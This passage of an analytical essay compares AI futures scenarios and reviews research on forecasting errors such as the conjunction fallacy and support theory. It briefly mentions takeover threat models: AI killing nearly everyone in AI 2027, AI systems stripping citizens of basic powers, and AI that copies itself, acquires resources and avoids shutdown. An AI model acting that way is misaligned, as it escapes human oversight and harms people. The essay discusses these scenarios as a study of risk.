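| Someone buys the output, and companies invest | The dividend replaces lost wages | Governments pay it, year after year |
| Cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value | Governments monitor data centres and the zones where fast growth happens | The monitoring works |
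| AI speeds up research across the economy | Vast numbers of expert-level AI systems work on science and technology | Experiments don't hold them back much |

The dividend addresses the problem in Citrini's scenario, where laid-off workers stop spending and demand collapses. The first two conditions are harder to meet. *The AI Industrial Explosion* found that even with every worker replaced, energy production would take four years to double and then about two years to double again. In AI 2040, the whole economy doubles every year, so the scenario also requires much better production methods or far more output from each unit of energy.

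Kokotajlo's argument meets the second condition mostly by definition, because it begins with AI that can do everything a person can, only faster and more cheaply. Such an AI leaves few weak links. Moll and Imas reply that AI differs from a million new workers. A new worker can handle a messy job or a customer who wants to talk to a human, and AI may not be able to do either for some time.

They consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline, and say even that would be massive. They are otherwise very optimistic about AI and expect its capabilities to keep increasing very rapidly. According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

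James Pethokoukis, an economics writer who is usually enthusiastic about faster growth, is harsher. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), he says the economic argument "isn't great" even for people who accept the technological one, which makes him wonder about the policy recommendations based on it. He adapts an old legal maxim about lying witnesses to propose that if a supposedly serious scenario has one plainly absurd premise, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd.

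That rule goes too far. Pethokoukis's doubts weaken the description of life under Plan A much more than the reasons for wanting a plan. If the economy grew by 5% a year instead of doubling, there would be no need to cap growth and no $1.6 million dividend, and probably far more than 8% of Americans would have jobs. But the case for an agreement with China rests mainly on the fear of losing control of superintelligence, and that loss of control doesn't require any particular rate of economic growth.

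The political steps are also weak, as Kokotajlo admits. He considers a major deal with China unlikely, and complete openness about research probably less likely still. The scenario is a recommendation, so this isn't the flaw it would be in a forecast, but it does mean that citing the 8% figure as his prediction would be wrong.

### Measured capabilities and real-world effects

The AI Futures Project paid a part-time consultant to suggest improvements to AI 2040 and then write up his remaining criticisms, which he published without the group's review. His first complaint was that readers can't tell which parts of the scenario its authors want and which they included only for realism. Kokotajlo concedes that the authors could have been clearer.

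The consultant's main economic objection concerns the gap between what AI can do in tests and what it has done to the world. Suppose someone had shown people in 2010 the test scores of today's AI and asked them to describe the world it exists in. He thinks they would have imagined that AI had gained enormous political power, made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or at least wiped out much white-collar work. Apart from the fast-growing revenue of AI companies, he found its effects underwhelming. Anyone who predicts sudden, enormous effects from the next advances should therefore explain why the gap won't persist. (He was writing in July. AI has since solved several famous mathematical problems, which makes his point about science weaker but not his point about the economy.)

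He suggests three possible explanations for the gap:

- AI relies on memory more than people do, so good results on familiar tasks make it look more capable than it is on unfamiliar ones.
- Weak links of the kind Jones describes hold back its effects.
- Many intelligent workers don't automatically add up to progress. Psychology has attracted brilliant people for decades, yet many of its findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments.

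The third explanation, which he favours, poses the biggest problem for AI 2040, because growth in that scenario comes from adding expert-level workers. If they can't build on one another's work, doubling their number won't double what they achieve.

Kokotajlo has some sympathy with the other criticisms but rejects this one. He has published predictions about AI's effects on society since 2021, and believes they have been fairly accurate overall. He overestimated AI's power to persuade people, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth. He also argues that companies already use AI to speed up their own research, and that this is probably the most important real-world effect.

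His reply is stronger for AI 2027, where the danger comes from research inside one company, than for AI 2040, where output can't double every year unless AI changes farms, hospitals and building sites too. The contribution to growth is also ambiguous evidence, because building a data centre adds to a country's measured output even if its AI never earns back the money.

A reader of the critique suggested that the gap is partly an illusion, because people misjudged what the tests meant. The reader argued that exam questions were easier to automate than anyone expected, whereas someone who knew only the length of the programming tasks AI could complete might have roughly predicted its economic effects. The consultant replied that the systems passing those exams are far from narrow by the standards of ten years ago, and that people were wrong about how much such general systems would change the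 world and could be wrong again.

Official statistics may also miss some of the effects. The newsletter Import AI describes a paper that puts the American AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025 and its growth at roughly 2,600% a year, after adjusting for quality. Standard figures for national output barely show this growth. But the rate measures how much more AI people are getting, not how much better off it makes them, and Jones's comparison with the computers of the 1970s shows that the two can be very different.

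The same gap appeared earlier in the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected advancing technology to make the economy grow faster and faster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no such acceleration. Growth rose above 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. In 2024 Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle". Rapid technical progress can therefore continue for decades without speeding up economic growth, though Kokotajlo could still be right, because computers in those years couldn't replace whole workers.

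Revenue would give an earlier signal than national output. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. OpenAI would earn that much in about six years if its revenue kept tripling, though its growth has recently stalled. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. In AI 2040, output is growing by about 85% a year by then, even though governments have already agreed to slow AI down.

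## Why the stories differ in detail, and whether detail improves a forecast

AI 2040 puts a dollar figure on the dividend that every American receives in 2035, whereas *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't even commit to a decade. The choice of end state can't explain this, because AI 2027 also has an AI killing nearly everyone, and it has a date for almost every step. An explanation should fit at least these five accounts:

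| Account | Detail | Precedent for the end state | Regular data | Routes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bubble | every link, but no date or trigger | many crashes | most of the chain | many triggers | warning |
| AI 2027 | almost every step dated | none | early steps | one, with two endings | forecast and warning |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | one illustrative story, no dates | none | little | many | warning |
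| *Gradual Disempowerment* | mechanisms, no dates or thresholds | none | early steps | several that reinforce one another | warning |
| AI 2040 | almost every step dated | none | early steps | one | recommendation |

### Five possible explanations

Precedent alone does not explain why some stories are more detailed than others. Critics of the AI boom can take their steps from the many earlier crashes, including the telecoms bust, in which a company financed its own customers. Nobody can do this for human extinction. But AI 2027 and AI 2040 are the most detailed accounts of all, and their end states have no precedent either.

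The number of precedents for a forecast also depends on whether it predicts that investors will abandon one kind of AI, which has happened often, or AI altogether, which has happened once. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an article in a Chinese business outlet, follows fifteen ideas that attracted AI investors over seventy years, such as expert systems, computer vision and self-driving cars. Funding for a single idea fell by more than half in 14 of 84 year-on-year comparisons. Private investment in AI as a whole hasn't halved in any year since 2013, because investors moved their money to the next idea. Money and people left the whole field together in the late 1980s, and attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

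The stories differ in detail partly because some have more data to draw on. Companies publish accounts every quarter, so the bubble story has figures for spending, debt and guarantees. AI 2027 only partly fits this explanation, because it relies on measured trends up to the end of 2026 but keeps giving dates after that. The bubble story doesn't fit it fully either, since it has the best data but gives no date. Data therefore help readers judge which details to trust, but are a poor predictor of how many details an author will supply.

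A lack of precedent could explain only some of the differences in detail between the stories. Every step in the bubble story has happened before, and the story is fairly detailed. Yudkowsky and Soares's story depends on several things happening for the first time, and they leave the route open. But AI 2027 depends on much the same things and describes them month by month. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives no dates, even though it starts with companies handing work to software, which happens every day.

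The type of argument better explains why the stories differ in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly every route leads to extinction, so describing one adds little to their case, just as a chess fan can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win without knowing his moves. Kokotajlo and his colleagues repeatedly asked what would happen next, a method that produces a single route even if many others exist. The type of argument also explains why the bubble story is specific about everything except the trigger, since its proponents think almost any event would be enough to set off the collapse. It doesn't explain why Yudkowsky and Soares spent three chapters on the Sable scenario.

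A story's purpose affects how much detail it has and which details it includes. Some stories are detailed because their writers wanted readers to picture the danger. Huxiu describes optimistic timetables as a tool for raising money, because they bring investors in before the technology works, and adds that much research would never get funded without them. Someone raising money needs a date and a promised payoff more than an account of the steps in between. Someone recommending a policy has to show how it would work, which is why AI 2040 includes tradable permits and a dividend. But warnings vary widely in detail. AI 2027 and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* take opposite approaches to detail in warning about the same danger, and central banks warn about AI debt with many figures and no story.

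### Why detailed stories seem likelier

Adding a detail to a forecast can never make it more probable. The chance that OpenAI goes bankrupt and Nvidia has to pay its rent can't be higher than the chance that OpenAI goes bankrupt. In general:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People often judge the longer version of a story to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described to 142 students a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and very bright and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

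In another group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier when Tversky and Kahneman spelled out that the shorter option included tellers who were feminists and tellers who weren't. They made this change because the first students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Training made the mistake less common, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it on a similar version.

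In July 1982 they also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations that year.

| Event in 1983 | Average estimate (geometric mean) |
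|---|---|
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption | 0.22% |
| Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% fall in consumption | 0.36% |

The forecasters rated the more detailed event more than three times as likely as the broader event that contains it. No individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a real danger that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was the worse estimate. The error would then be an oversight rather than faulty logic, but the forecasters' estimates would still have depended on whether the question included a story.

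Much of a detailed story's persuasiveness comes from the plausible causes it suggests. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58% chose the longer answer. Only 29% chose it when the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man. This is a problem for anyone who judges forecasts by their causal chains, because naming a mechanism makes a link easier to check but can also make it more convincing than it should be.

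Marcus made this complaint about AI 2027 in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, where he compares it to the Linda problem. He calls it masterful at making a nightmare vivid, but objects that it gives no probabilities for other scenarios. He overlooks the slowdown ending and the wide ranges in the supplements, although neither gives a probability for the whole story. Yudkowsky had used the Istanbul results similarly in his 2007 post *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. In his 2025 book, he declined to commit to a route.

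A chain of steps can seem too likely when read as a story, but putting a probability on every step and multiplying them tends to make it seem too unlikely, as Yudkowsky's warning about the multiple-stage fallacy suggests. One way to reduce both errors is to count cases, since people make the conjunction error much less often when they think about frequencies. A reader of AI 2027 could imagine 100 futures, ask in how many of them AI automates coding by the end of 2027, and then ask in how many of those it goes on to take over.

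### Listing more ways for something to happen

A forecaster can also add detail by listing different routes to the same outcome. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the effect of such lists in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. If s is how strong the evidence for a description seems, then:

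Judged probability of H rather than A = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe seems to have a strength of 20, and the evidence that it won't seems to have a strength of 80. The judged probability of a catastrophe is then 20 out of 100, or 20%. If someone replaces "a catastrophe" with "a pandemic, a war, a cyberattack or some other catastrophe", and the evidence for these seems to have a combined strength of 35, the judged probability rises to 30%, though the event is the same. If someone instead lists ways of avoiding a catastrophe, and the evidence against one then seems to have a strength of 120, the judged probability falls to 14%. With both lists, it is 23%.

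Doctors show the same pattern. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. One group saw two possible diagnoses plus "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. The other group saw a list that also named three of the diagnoses covered by "none of the above". They gave those three and the remainder a total of 69%, and gave one of the original two diagnoses about half the probability that the first group did.

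That could be an improvement, because a list may remind a doctor of diseases they had forgotten. A second experiment is harder to defend. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each doctor judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
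| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the estimates add up to 164%. Each outcome seemed more likely when it was considered alone.

Reading Critch and Tsimerman's five ways for everyone to die will therefore probably raise most people's estimate of the risk, and reading the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues will probably lower it, even if neither list tells them anything new. A long list of possible triggers will probably also raise their estimate of the risk of a market crash. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking the alternatives into specific cases too, and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. Someone who has read five routes to extinction should also read several ways of preventing it before estimating the risk.

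Tversky and Kahneman point out a bias in the other direction. People who judge probabilities by telling stories tend to overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with one that can happen in many ways, each unlikely, such as the plan failing. The scenario in AI 2027 may therefore seem more likely than it is. A convergence argument describes no route, so people may underrate its conclusion if many routes do lead there.

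### What detail is good for

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they think it is misleading to use them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

Detail also gives critics specific claims to dispute. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Scott Alexander's hope that AI 2027 would be "concrete and detailed enough" to make readers disagree and respond with their own forecasts, and then does both. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* goes through the scenario line by line and considers, for example, a 50% speed-up in work on algorithms by early 2026 plausible but too fast. Critics also found the mistakes in the timelines model that moved its median date by more than two years, which they couldn't have done if the account had no numbers.

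But a wrong detail doesn't always matter. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. The forecasts were often right about a trend but wrong about the company or the date. In 2018, for instance, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

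AI 2027 also includes details that don't bear on its main forecast. It was wrong about Nvidia's share price in 2026, but that error shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk from superintelligence. The useful details are the ones that would change the forecast if they turned out differently.

### Looking for the details that matter

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such details systematically. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate forecasting, for *Conditional Trees*. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot.

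The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. For each, eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event was, and how high they would put the extinction risk if it happened and if it didn't. A question's score, called its value of information, depends on how much these risk estimates change and how likely the event is.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's other main study of AI risk, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example of why the chance of an event matters. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the typical sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the typical sceptic gave such incidents only a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn very little from waiting to see whether they happened.

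Questions from the interviews that will have an answer by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. McCaslin and colleagues express each score as a share of what a forecaster would learn from knowing whether extinction will happen:

| Question | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | 6.3% |
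| Do AI systems in some country take basic powers from many people by 2030? | 3.6% |
| How much revenue does deep learning earn by 2030? | 1.7% |
| Best of the ten popular questions | 0.3% |

The second question has exact conditions, one of which is that AI systems stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. *Gradual Disempowerment* has no thresholds like this. Revenue is also the most important number in the bubble story, so it bears on two very different end states.

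Even the best question provides only about a sixteenth of the information that forecasters would like. The scores come from eight fairly sceptical people, who made some of their estimates very quickly. Still, the method is better than adding details for the sake of a good story.

### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 experts on AI risk who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

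The median sceptic first put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and ended at 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because politicians had started to pay attention to the risk. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The best question for reducing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expect the answer to narrow the gap for a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Almost all of the disagreement is about things nobody will observe by then.

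The sceptics and the worried group disagreed partly about causal chains themselves. Three sceptics said they disagreed with the worried group mainly because extinction requires a long series of specific things to go wrong, which they thought unlikely. Members of the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and some didn't think they were describing a series at all. One put the chance of extinction at around 60% but declined to make "a strong claim about a specific causal pathway". This participant expected people to lose control to a more capable AI by default, much as other mammals lost control of the planet to humans. The number of unprecedented steps in a story may therefore do more to explain how readers judge it than how authors write it.

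Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how economic growth of more than 15% a year by 2070 would affect the risk. Ten participants said it would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close. Such growth would therefore support the transformation story, but it wouldn't be clear evidence for or against the extinction story.

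The two groups were much closer about the long run. One group put the chance of AI causing extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years at 30%, and the other put it at 40%. But they disagreed about timing. The typical worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this by 2450.

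### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

With the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025. These are the median forecasts and the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
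| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI's results well on most tests of ability, but they predicted its effects in the world badly. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because they had less good data on those effects. Although they expected fast progress, they underestimated how much customers would pay. The survey had given them an out-of-date figure for revenue, but even if they had started from the right figure and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

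An earlier group expected much slower progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. It reported the first 38 results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

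Promises from the industry have erred the other way. Huxiu collected 239 public promises and predictions about AI with a target year, going back to 1958, and reports that people met about 10% of them on time. The figure is 13 out of the 124 for which it lists an outcome, not out of all 239:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Met on time | 13 |
| Met late | 5 |
| Partly met | 17 |
| Not met | 89 |

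The forecasts that were met late took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised. But the collection isn't a fair sample of AI forecasts. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, and 95 concern self-driving cars, which have to work on real roads and satisfy regulators as well as pass tests. Recent forecasts of what AI can do in tests have more often been too slow than too fast, so this evidence doesn't justify multiplying every date in AI 2027 by three.

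### Steps that have not come due

So far there is only weak evidence that people who forecast the early steps well are more likely to be right about the later ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on existential risk. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected this later.

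One reason is that the stories share their early steps, and a forecasting record helps us choose between two stories only where their predictions differ. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and someone who expects it to kill everyone can both correctly predict rising scores in mathematics. The grading of AI 2027 has the same limit, since a correct forecast of computing power is weak evidence about what goals an AI will have.

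Track records should be more useful for the bubble story, because its later steps concern the same things as its early ones: revenue, debt and share prices. But they still give little reason for confidence. The State of AI Report did worst on investment and geopolitics, scoring 38% in each with half credit for partial hits, compared with 75% on what the industry would do. The difference could be partly chance, since each of the two weak subjects had only four graded forecasts.

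Forecasters often predict events too early, so a missed date is only modest evidence against an end state. But a forecaster who can always claim to be early, as Marcus can with his undated warnings of a collapse, can never be proved wrong.

More results from the 2022 tournament will arrive in 2030, when many of the questions in *Conditional Trees* will also have answers. These can show whether people change their minds as they said they would, though not who is right about 2100. The median sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues said they would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If that happens and the sceptics stay at 0.1%, their forecasts never depended on the evidence they named.
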